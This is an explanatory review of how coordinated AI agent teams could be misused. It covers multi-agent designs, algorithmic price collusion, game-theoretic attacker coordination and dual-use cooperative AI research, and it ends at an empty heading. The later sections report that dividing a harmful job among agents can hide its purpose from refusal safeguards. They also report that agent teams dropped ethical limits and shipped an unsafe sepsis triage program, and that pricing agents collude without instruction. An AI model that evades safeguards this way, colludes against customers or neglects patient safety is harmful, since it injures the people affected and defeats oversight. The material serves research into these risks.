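# How better coordination among AI agents could be misused

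## What coordination among AI agents is, and when it counts as misuse

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on the results. While a simple chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent can search the web, read the results, search again and run a program, continuing until it has an answer or uses up its budget. Most agents today consist of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, running in a loop with access to such tools. An agent's operator is the person or group that sets its goal and runs it.

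Operators also run agents in groups, called multi-agent systems, because a group can finish work that a single agent can't. Coordination means fitting several agents' actions together so that the group achieves what the agents would not achieve by acting separately. The ability to divide up work can help a group commit fraud as well as research a question. Some researchers therefore call work on cooperation among AI systems dual-use, meaning that it can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends.

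### How a team of agents works

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a common design in which a lead agent plans the work and hands parts of it to subagents. The lead agent saves its plan to a memory outside the model, because the model can hold only about 200,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time and might otherwise lose the plan. It then creates subagents and gives each one an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. The subagents search at the same time and send back what they find. The lead agent combines the findings, creates more subagents if there are gaps, and passes the result to a final agent that matches each claim to its source. In one task, Anthropic asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The multi-agent system,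 in which each subagent might take a batch of companies, found the right board members, but a single agent making one search after another did not.

Dividing the work well took some effort. Early versions created 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent gave a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

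This kind of coordination is centralised, meaning that a lead agent assigns the tasks. In decentralised coordination, agents adjust to one another without a leader. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project at the same company in which Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler (a program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run) without a leader. An agent claimed a task by placing a text file in a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control software forced the second to pick another. The agents also left notes about failed approaches and remaining work in the shared code, which served as the team's memory. After two weeks and just under $20,000, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the core of the Linux operating system.

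A swarm is a large group of agents working in parallel on a shared objective, with or without a leader. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows how large swarms can now be. The group that solved this problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached the solution 88 hours after the first agents started, and the agents sent 2.7 million messages in that time. OpenAI's researchers also used an AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group of agents and pass them to the others.

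### Coordination, cooperation and collusion

Two cars that have to make way for an ambulance face a pure coordination problem. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one language model on the American rule of pulling over to the right and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Each trained model followed a good rule and had nothing to gain from blocking the road, but their actions didn't fit together.

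Cooperation means acting jointly for mutual benefit, including when each party has some reason not to. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) gives the example of a car that needs to cross several lanes of heavy traffic. Another driver will make room only if the first car will keep moving and not settle in the lane in front. Both drivers know which actions would fit together, but neither has a promise from the other that they can rely on.

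Collusion is cooperation, often secret, that benefits those who take part at the expense of others. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that set prices automatically. Hammond and colleagues report that margins then rose by 28% in markets with two competing sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarises research which found that margins rose where both sellers had adopted such software but not where only one had. The stations gained at motorists' expense. So a group can coordinate without any conflict of interest to overcome, and whether its cooperation is collusion depends on how it affects people outside the group.

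### Common-interest and mixed-motive games

Game theory makes the difference more exact. A game is any situation in which each player's result depends on what the others do. In a common-interest game, as Dafoe and colleagues define it, whatever raises one player's payoff raises the others' too. The two cars and the ambulance are an example. The table below gives illustrative payoffs, first for car A and then for car B.

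| | B pulls left | B pulls right |
|---|---|---|
| **A pulls left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A pulls right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two AI agents driving cars can use either side of the road, as long as both choose the same one. If they can communicate, the problem nearly disappears, because one can announce its move and the other can follow, and neither has a reason to lie or deviate. The problem remains when they have no time or no channel for a message. Communication works here because the agents have a common interest, which requires them to rank the outcomes identically. Hammond and colleagues point out that two agents who want the same prize don't share an interest if only one of them can win it.

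In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Suppose two petrol stations, A and B, each choose a high or low price every day.

| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices high** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A prices low** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Station A earns more that day by pricing low, whether B prices high (4 instead of 3) or low (1 instead of 0), and the same goes for B. If they play once, both price low and earn 1, although both would prefer to earn 3. An announcement doesn't help, because the station that makes it still gains by undercutting. Repeated play can keep prices high. Suppose each station prices high until the other undercuts it, and low from then on. Undercutting then earns 1 extra today but loses 2 on every later day. With these numbers, high prices hold as long as each station values tomorrow's profit at a third or more of today's,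 and they can hold without the stations communicating.

The table leaves out the motorists, whose money funds the payoffs in the top left corner. The same numbers could describe two countries deciding whether to honour an arms treaty, and most people would be glad to see them reach 3, 3. The structure of a game doesn't show whether outsiders should welcome the players' cooperation.

Which game the agents are in matters for misuse. Hammond and colleagues suggest that common-interest games are most likely to arise in practice when one operator runs several agents on one task. The members of a human gang play a mixed-motive game, since any of them can run off with the money or talk to the police. An operator who gives every agent the same goal may avoid much of that problem, to the extent that the agents actually pursue it.

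### Where a harmful team fits among multi-agent risks

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' objectives and by whether cooperation among the agents is desirable. In miscoordination, agents with the same objective fail to align their actions, as with the two cars. Conflict is any outcome of a mixed-motive game in which some player could do better without another doing worse. It includes wars, lawsuits and overfishing. In one simulation of shared fisheries, pastures and polluted land, the best language models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. In collusion, agents cooperate where they shouldn't, as in a market that depends on competition.

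An adversarial AI team consists of several AI agents that pursue a shared harmful aim for one or more malicious operators. Such a team doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. If the team works, there is no miscoordination, and its members are not in conflict with each other. The team and its victim are in conflict in the everyday sense, but a theft that only moves money from one to the other need not leave any joint gain unused.

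Collusion is the closest concept to misused coordination. Hammond and colleagues define it as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and they extend it to agents that have compatible interests but are "jointly misaligned". But it is hard to say whose wishes make cooperation unwanted. The victims and the public don't want it, but the operator does, and the agents may be doing exactly what the operator intends. More generally, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that future AI with broad, human-like abilities would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse even if it were aligned with people's goals, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk.

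Hammond and colleagues discuss harmful teams under multi-agent security, one of seven risk factors they list separately from the failures. This category includes swarm attacks and the manipulation of people on a large scale. Among the precursors they name are networks of machines that flood a website with traffic and groups of bots that vote down harmless posts. For security problems, they write, the agents' objectives may be largely irrelevant. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar split. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 documents and puts "malicious actors & misuse" and "multi-agent risks" under different headings. A criminal's team of agents belongs under both, but is easy to overlook because only 7% of the frameworks reviewed covered multi-agent risks.

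### What makes it misuse

Whether AI agents are being misused therefore depends on the person who runs them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the intent of its developer. It distinguishes misuse from misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm that the developer didn't intend, and from mistakes, in which the system doesn't know that harm will follow.

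The definition works better for agent teams without the clause about the developer. An operator can build a team from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, and a developer can also be a malicious operator. The definition then depends on the operator's intent. Slattery and colleagues usefully count a risk as intentional when the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. A fraudster may bear the victims no ill will, but their loss is part of the plan. The harm must also be a wrong of some kind, such as theft or deception. A firm whose agents find it cheaper suppliers expects its rivals to lose business, but that isn't misuse.

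The border between misuse and other AI risks is still not sharp. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks. They separated harm that requires a human to use AI as a weapon from dangers that stem from an AI system's abilities and could also come about through misalignment or accident, but noted that the two overlap in practice. Three cases show how well intent works as a test for misuse.

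**A criminal directs a team.** Suppose an operator asks for the same list of board members as before, but plans to impersonate them in messages to their companies' finance departments. The subagents run the same searches, and each search looks harmless. This is still misuse, because the operator expects people to lose money through deception. No agent has to malfunction or disobey.

**Pricing programs settle on high prices without being told to.** Two firms might each let a program set their prices and tell it to earn as much as possible. *Who Leads and Who Collects* traces the modern research on this to the finding that independent learning programs, using only their own past profits, arrive at prices above the competitive level. Work reviewed in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that language-model agents also collude without communicating, and that they do so across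 different wordings of their instructions. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adopts the term "autonomous algorithmic collusion" for such results, where no human designed the programs to collude. This harms customers, but it isn't misuse if neither firm expected it. Antitrust law also has trouble with such cases because it generally requires an agreement. The case roughly fits what Shah and colleagues call structural risks, in which no single agent is at fault. The fit is imperfect because they reserve the category for harms that a change to one person or one system would not have prevented, and in a town with two sellers, changing one program might be enough.

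The same pricing program can also be misused by one manager and not by another, depending on whether they expect it to cause harm. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites evidence that a pricing program's design determines whether prices end up competitive. A manager who learns this and picks a design because it will keep prices high expects the harm and is misusing the program. From outside, this manager may be hard to tell apart from one who picked the same design without expecting high prices.

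**A lawful group posts one message.** Five hundred members of a campaign against a new road agree to post the same sentence on the same morning. This is coordination but not misuse, even though it may well help them defeat the road's supporters in the argument. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy forbids using inauthentic accounts on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram to deceive people about who is speaking, whatever the message. In the most serious form, "coordinated inauthentic behavior", false identities are central to the operation, and the operators work to evade detection or to appear authentic. The campaigners do neither, since they post under their own names. One person who sends the same sentence through agents posing as 500 residents uses false identities and tries to make them appear authentic, so readers mistake one opinion for 500. A company's policy doesn't settle what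 is right, but this one sensibly objects to the deception rather than the coordination. A harder case is one where 500 real members each let an agent write and post for them. Since the people and their opinions are real, this probably passes the test of intent, even if readers overestimate how much effort the members made.

### What coordination adds

To call something misuse is not yet to say that coordination made it worse. A criminal with a team of agents might do as much damage with one agent that runs a better model, or with fifty copies of the same agent that never exchange a message. If *H* stands for the harm that an operator can do, coordination contributes the difference between two quantities:

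*H*(*n* agents working together) − *H*(*n* separate copies of the same agent with the same budget)

Tests of harmless teams show how easy it is to misjudge how much coordination itself contributes. On Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, a team of agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. But when the company analysed a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance by itself, and the company concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens. Some of a team's advantage may therefore come from doing more work, which separate copies can also do. The choice of model also mattered a lot, since moving to a newer model improved performance more than doubling the old model's token budget did.

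In Carlini's compiler project, by contrast, coordination determined whether extra agents helped. When the 16 agents reached the Linux kernel, which is one giant task, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so 15 of them were in effect useless. Carlini then changed the tests so that an existing compiler handled most of the files and each agent could look for faults in a different part of the rest. The extra agents began to help again, with the same model and the same number of copies.

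Running comparisons like Carlini's on harmful tasks would give the clearest evidence of how much harm coordination adds beyond what a stronger model or more copies of it would add. These comparisons would keep the model and the budget fixed and change only the coordination.

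## What a coordinated team can do that a single agent cannot

A team of agents can outdo a single agent by searching in parallel, sharing what its members find, dividing up a job, checking one another's work, and acting at the same moment or in the same place. Separate copies of an agent provide some of these gains without coordinating. They do well at parallel search, for example, but can fail almost completely at a task that requires all of them to make the same choice.

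### Parallel search and shared findings

When an operator can score answers automatically, the simplest way to use many agents is to run them separately and keep the best result. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 attempts lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5. The first few agents therefore help much more than the later ones. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 12 long tasks in fields such as geophysics, machine learning and formal mathematics. Fifty separate agents achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 did.

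Coordination can make the search more efficient by keeping agents from trying the same approach twice. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) describes a set-up in which identical agents race to create numbered folders, each standing for a different approach, so no two agents can claim the same one. An operator could get part of this benefit without any messages between agents by giving each one a different starting instruction.

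Separate copies can't build on each other's discoveries, though. Wang and colleagues gave teams of ten agents a forum where any member could post and read notes, with no leader and no assigned roles. On a task of classifying the nodes of a network, one agent scored 52.1 on average, the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1, and a team of ten scored 79.0. All ran the same model for 12 hours. Extra copies thus account for about 17 points of the team's gain over a single agent, and sharing for another 10. A team of ten also beat the best of ten separate agents on seven of the other 11 tasks. In the forum, agents mostly reported what they had tried and how it had scored, and good results spread quickly. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes.

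The same copying makes a large team settle on one approach too early. Wang and colleagues tried a single team of 100 on four tasks, and on each one the best of ten separate teams of ten scored 8% to 30% higher. On two of those tasks, the team of 100 also did worse than the best of 100 agents that didn't communicate. The evidence on such large teams is thin, because each size had only one to five runs and the forum's index showed only the newest and unread posts. The ten small teams also beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, with scores 27% higher on average. The gain was largest where single agents rarely succeeded. On a formal mathematics task, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best separate agent scored 19.0.

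Coordination can also partly make up for using a weaker model. The teams ran a small model with 27 billion parameters, and a team of ten cost about as much as one or two agents running GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger OpenAI model. For the price of five GPT-5.6-sol agents, teams of the small model did better than GPT-5.6-sol on four of eight tasks.

### Division of labour

If an operator gives every copy the whole job, a hundred copies finish no sooner than one. To save time, the agents must do different parts of it. Amdahl's law, a rule from the study of parallel computers, limits how much time they can save. Suppose one agent needs 1 unit of time for the job, and a share *p* of the work can be done in parallel. The remaining 1 − *p* takes as long as before, while *N* agents finish the parallel part in *p*/*N*. The speed-up is therefore

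*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

A team of 100 agents can finish a job about 9 times as fast as one agent if 90% of the work can be done in parallel (*p* = 0.9), and about 50 times as fast if 99% can (*p* = 0.99). Adding more agents can never make the first job more than 10 times as fast, because a tenth of the work must still be done in sequence.

An operator who pays for every agent until the job ends pays for *N* agents for 1/*S* of the time one agent would take, so the cost is *N*/*S* = *N*(1 − *p*) + *p* times that of one agent. The table lists the speed-up, then the cost, both relative to one agent.

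| Parallel share of the work | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***p* = 0.5** | 1.8 and 5.5 | 2.0 and 50.5 | 2.0 and 500.5 |
| ***p* = 0.9** | 5.3 and 1.9 | 9.2 and 10.9 | 9.9 and 100.9 |
| ***p* = 0.99** | 9.2 and 1.1 | 50.3 and 2.0 | 91.0 and 11.0 |

An operator who pays by the token doesn't pay for idle agents but does pay for the messages agents send, a cost that Amdahl's law ignores. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested the law on teams of one to five agents, using sets of 20 small programming tasks. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. As the law predicts, teams gained most when the tasks were independent of each other. When most tasks depended on earlier ones, teams used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

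Those teams received their assignments in advance. When the agents had to choose their own tasks, the median speed-up fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent working alone. Agents overwrote each other's files and started on tasks before the groundwork was ready. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. One advantage of self-organisation was that faster agents could take over work from slower ones.

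By contrast, when Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a lead agent that assigned the work, the teams did worse than separate agents on all three tasks with reported results. The kind of work probably explains the difference. Mieczkowski and colleagues had a fixed list of tasks and knew which depended on which, so someone could divide them sensibly at the start. In Wang and colleagues' open-ended searches, nobody knew in advance which approach would work, and workers had to wait for the lead agent to pass on what others had found.

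A larger team also uses more tokens in total, even when each agent uses fewer. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between 1 and 32 agents build web applications such as an online shop and a library system. Each agent used the fewest tokens when there were about eight agents, but the total kept rising as more were added. Tokens per agent don't measure the quality of the result or the time it takes, so eight is not necessarily the best team size.

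Under Amdahl's law, large teams save the most time when *p* is close to 1. Jobs like this, including harmful ones, often have parts that hardly depend on one another, so they also need the least coordination. An operator who wants to send 10,000 different letters needs 10,000 addresses and enough copies of an agent, but the agents never have to communicate. Coordination matters more when the parts have to fit into one product, as with Carlini's compiler.

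### Mutual checking

Teams can catch errors that one agent would miss. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that teams whose work was checked, either by a lead agent or through debate among equals, made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents. The largest reduction was 31.4% in financial analysis, where the answers contain numbers that are easy to verify. Agents that worked separately and had their answers simply joined together made 4.6% more errors than a single agent.

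Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold among separate agents and 4.4-fold under a lead agent. These figures are estimates of the extra work that errors caused, based on logs of the agents' activity. The share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

Checking matters most when one confused member can ruin the work of all the others. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) used a detective game in which each agent knew only some of the facts and any agent could end the game by naming a culprit. A small program estimated how uncertain each agent was about its next move and restarted the conversation when failure looked likely. With models that are now old, such as GPT-4o, this improved results by up to 17.4% in the detective game and up to 20% in a game about shared fishing grounds. The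 program did the checking, not the other agents, so the experiment shows the value of checking rather than of teamwork. An operator with a reliable automatic test can get much of that value from separate copies of an agent by discarding every answer that fails. Without such a test, the copies can vote, but voting helps little if they all run the same model and make the same mistake.

### Acting at the same time or in the same place

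Some tasks fail unless every member of a group makes the same choice. Suppose *n* attackers want to enter a building that has two entrances and a guard who can watch only one. The attack succeeds only if all the attackers choose the unguarded entrance, but they can't see where the guard is. The guard may know how the attackers decide but not which entrances they will choose.

First, let the attackers choose independently, with attacker *i* going left with probability *p*ᵢ. If the guard is on the right, the attack succeeds with probability

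*L* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

and if the guard is on the left, with probability

*R* = (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

A guard who knows these probabilities will choose the entrance that is worse for them, so the attackers can guarantee only the smaller of *L* and *R*. *L* × *R* is the product of *n* factors of the form *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). Each factor equals 1/4 − (*p*ᵢ − 1/2)², which is at most 1/4, so *L* × *R* is at most 1/4ⁿ. The smaller of *L* and *R* is never greater than the square root of their product, so it is at most 1/2ⁿ. The attackers reach this bound if each tosses a fair coin, because *L* and *R* then both equal 1/2ⁿ.

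If the attackers share one secret coin, they can all go left on heads and right on tails, and they succeed with probability 1/2 wherever the guard is. No plan can guarantee more, because a guard who also tosses a fair coin will be at their chosen entrance half the time. Sharing the coin raises the guaranteed chance of success from 1/4 to 1/2 for two attackers, and from 1/32 (about 3%) to 1/2 for five, a 16-fold increase.

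In this game, each additional copy that acts independently halves the attackers' chance of success. The result of the coin flip must also stay secret. If the attackers simply agree to go left and the guard finds out, they always fail.

The result depends heavily on the rule that every attacker has to get in. If only one has to, five attackers who toss separate coins succeed with probability 31/32, and coordination can add only the remaining 1/32, by sending at least one attacker to each entrance. Many harmful acts need only a few successes like this. A fraudster who writes to a thousand people, for example, usually needs only a few replies.

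The theory behind this example comes from von Stengel and Koller, who in 1997 studied teams whose members all receive the same payoff and face a single adversary. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) explains that they introduced the team-maxmin equilibrium, which gives the team the best result it can guarantee when its members randomise separately. In the entrance game that value is 1/2ⁿ. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) compares the team-maxmin value with the value for a team whose members can correlate their choices, which is 1/2 in the entrance game.

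*Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) extended the theory to games with several moves. In one of its examples, the adversary picks one of *m* options and the team wins only if all *n* members pick the same one. Independent members can guarantee a 1/*m*ⁿ chance of winning, and members who agree on a random plan beforehand can guarantee 1/*m*. With two options, this is the same as the entrance game. With three options and five members, the guarantees are 1/243 and 1/3.

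Communication during the game can help even more. In another of their examples, one member is a spy who sees the adversary's move and reports it to the others, so the team wins every time. In the entrance game, this would be a lookout who tells the attackers where the guard is standing. The shared coin requires contact only before the attack, but the lookout must be able to send a message during it.

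Celli and Gatti chose these examples to show how much a team can lose when it can't coordinate. In their tests on randomly generated games, teams that couldn't communicate did only slightly worse than teams that could. The entrance game therefore proves that coordination can be decisive, but isn't evidence that it usually is.

A team with a shared coin is equivalent to a single player who controls every member. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) calls this player the coordinator. The coordinator is only a mathematical device for people at two doors, but it's a practical option for software, since one agent can often operate several accounts or programs at once. An operator may therefore not need a team to get matching actions. Sometimes a team can match its actions using only a clock, as with the campaigners who agreed to post on the same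 morning.

### How teams compare with single agents

Kim and colleagues compared teams with single agents on ordinary tasks. They tested 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave each team the same total computing budget as a single agent. In one design, the agents worked separately and their answers were combined without comparison. This closely resembles the separate copies in the formula for *H*, although those copies would do better if someone picked out the best answer. The table shows how often a single agent succeeded and the relative change in success rate with separate copies and with a team under a lead agent.

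| Type of task | Single agent | Separate copies | Team with a lead agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Across all the team designs, the average change was −0.3%, so on average a team used the budget about as well as a single agent. Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could study company filings while others looked at regulation and business operations, but copies working separately achieved most of that gain. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three turns. A team split this into research, inventory and crafting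 jobs, and only the crafting job was necessary.

The led team did better than the separate copies on five of the six types of task, but on four of those five it did about as well as a single agent or worse. On those four, coordination mostly made up for the loss from splitting a fixed budget among several agents. Equal partners sometimes did better than a led team. They outperformed a single agent by 9.2% on web research and 5.6% on office tasks.

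Teams rarely helped once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This was the most robust pattern, though the tests of software repair and command-line work used only 20 problems each. The models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also well behind the best ones now. Stronger models probably gain less from teamwork on these benchmarks and more on tasks that are still hard for them. When Wang and colleagues switched to a stronger model, teams likewise added little on tasks that were easy for it and a lot on tasks that were hard.

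Another study found no advantage for teams on questions that require combining several facts. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one agent with five team designs on four models, giving each the same token budget for reasoning. The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too little for useful reasoning. With 500 tokens, it answered an average of 39.0% of questions correctly, compared with 38.0% for the best team design.

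Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has read and worked out, and *M* the messages that a team passes on. If the messages are made from *C* alone, then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. An ideal agent that reads everything will therefore do at least as well as one that reads only the messages. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered texts, however, and here a team that filters the material well can catch up or even win. The theorem also doesn't cover teams whose members go out and collect new information.

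Agents that write code together may also make conflicting changes. *CooperBench* (2026) gave two related programming tasks either to one agent or to two agents that could talk to each other. With every model tested, the pairs succeeded less often than the single agents, and communication didn't raise their success rate. On a set of tasks that allowed larger groups, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

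These results seem to conflict with the large gains from shared forums because the studies made different comparisons. Kim and colleagues and Tran and Kiela gave one agent as much computing power as the whole team. Wang and colleagues compared teams mainly with the same number of separate agents. Their results also suggest why a single agent can't always make use of a larger budget. Doubling an agent's working time from 6 to 12 hours on the network task raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for 6 hours used the same total working time and added 5.4 points. A team helps most when one agent has run out of ideas and others can still try something new.

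### Why splitting a task can hide its purpose

Dividing up a job can also change what agents are willing to do. An agent that would refuse a whole plan may still carry out its own part, because whether a task is harmful can depend on how its parts fit together. For example, an agent might compile a list of board members without knowing that a criminal wants it for impersonation. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but they mostly test this with one agent and one user.

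Agents in teams can overlook harm even when nobody hides it from them. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated consultancies and software teams on 12 tasks. The teams met business goals better than single agents did but followed the ethical rules set for the models less closely. Team members concentrated on narrow problems and dropped ethical limits that applied to the whole job.

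*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams. In one experiment, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models did not always do worse in teams. When the task was to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the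 five models, at 3 points.

Judging from the logs, no agent in the teams seems to have taken full responsibility for safety. Teams tested the finished sepsis program less often than single agents did, noticed the danger to patients less often, and were less likely to fix it when they noticed. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker in the news task. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole product and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

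A malicious operator has no reason to appoint such an agent. Splitting a task could therefore weaken a safeguard that works on a single agent. The extent is uncertain, since Srinivasan and colleagues studied lawful projects with a stated safety goal and used only Anthropic's models. A person can also split a job without a coordinated team, by dividing it among separate copies and combining the results by hand, so a team mainly saves labour. If a lead agent divides the job, it usually has to understand the aim well enough to plan the work, so it may still recognise the harm and refuse.

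## Why research on cooperation is called dual-use

During the Cold War, export-control officials used the term "dual-use" for goods with both civilian and military uses. Researchers in cooperative AI, which studies how AI can help people and machines improve their joint welfare, now apply it to some of the skills they hope to build. Dafoe and colleagues, who set out the field's aims in 2020, listed three possible downsides: cooperation can harm people outside the group, the skills behind it can also serve coercion and deception, and it often depends on coercion and competition.

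### Three possible downsides

Trade among criminals shows how cooperation can harm outsiders. A buyer of stolen card numbers can't sue a seller who takes the money and sends nothing. Markets on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities, therefore let customers rate sellers. A seller with good ratings would lose future business by cheating, so strangers can trust each other enough to trade. The trade benefits them both but harms the cardholders. Dafoe and colleagues also mention auction bidders who collude on prices at the seller's expense.

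Coercion means getting something from another party through threats or force, and it draws on many of the same skills as cooperation. A negotiator who understands the other side can find a deal that suits both, or work out which threat would hurt most. When interests conflict, honest negotiators and fraudsters both need to send messages that others believe and to recognise lies.

Coercion also helps sustain cooperation. Two firms can rely on a contract partly because a court can punish either one for breaking it. Groups often learn to cooperate in order to beat other groups, and Dafoe and colleagues suggest that strong competition between groups may be a good way to teach agents cooperative skills. But agents that learn this way may also get better at coercing and defeating opponents, and developers may find it hard to teach one set of skills without the other.

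The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of an online course, describes four capabilities as dual-use: credible commitment, theory of mind, sanctioning and opponent shaping. It argues more generally that almost any ability to influence how others learn, behave or understand the world can contribute to safety or to danger, depending on the circumstances.

### Credible commitment

A commitment is credible if others have good reason to believe that an agent will do what it announced. Commitments are often hard to make credible because keeping its word can be against the agent's interests once the other party has acted.

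Suppose agent B can deliver goods to agent A, and A promises to pay for them afterwards. B's cost is 1, the price is 2, and the goods are worth 3 to A. In a separate situation, A threatens to damage B's computers unless B pays 5. Carrying out the threat would cost A 2 and B 10. The table shows A's payoff and then B's, after B has delivered the goods or refused the demand.

| | A keeps its word | A breaks its word | A breaks its word and loses a deposit of 3 |
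|---|---|---|---|
| **A promised to pay, and B delivered** | 1, 1 | 3, −1 | 0, −1 |
| **A made a threat, and B refused** | −2, −10 | 0, 0 | −3, 0 |

Without a deposit, A does better in both situations by breaking its word. B can foresee this, so it neither delivers the goods nor gives in to the threat, and both agents end up with 0.

Suppose A places a deposit of 3 with a program that returns the money only if A does what it announced. The same deposit makes keeping its word the better choice for A in both rows. In the first, B delivers the goods and each agent gains 1, for a joint gain of 2. In the second, B gives in to the threat because losing 5 is better than losing 10, which only moves 5 from B to A. A gets its deposit back in both cases.

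The payoffs in the threat come from *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent suffering on a vast scale. Clifton expects AI to change which commitments are possible, for example because programs can show each other their source code. The agenda describes a construction by Tennenholtz in which two programs play the petrol stations' game only once but can read each other's code first. Each program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, so cooperation holds without repeated play. Two pricing programs could use this method to keep prices high. The method works only if each side can verify that the code it reads controls the other's actions.

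When both sides can make commitments, each has a reason to commit first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, both lose 10. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash. Clifton worries that AI systems or their overseers will rush to commit to threats in the same way. Transparency could reduce or increase this risk. A country that monitors its rival may discover a doomsday device before the device is ready, but a driver has more reason to throw out the wheel if the other driver can see it.

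Clifton also considers how the agenda's own research could backfire, since a better understanding of commitment might make threats more effective and more common. Clifton proposes studying ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets to learn what makes targets vulnerable. The agenda also suggests protecting targets with surrogate goals, where an agent adopts an additional goal that attracts threats but whose loss does no real harm. Despite these concerns, the Center on Long-Term Risk calls making powerful systems more cooperative "robustly valuable".

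*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly describes commitment as having no "inherent ethical valence". In one example, two elected representatives have to divide public money between education and social care. If one uses an AI assistant to lock in a position, the other has fewer options. But assistants could also search through far more possible binding agreements than people can discuss face to face.

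### Theory of mind

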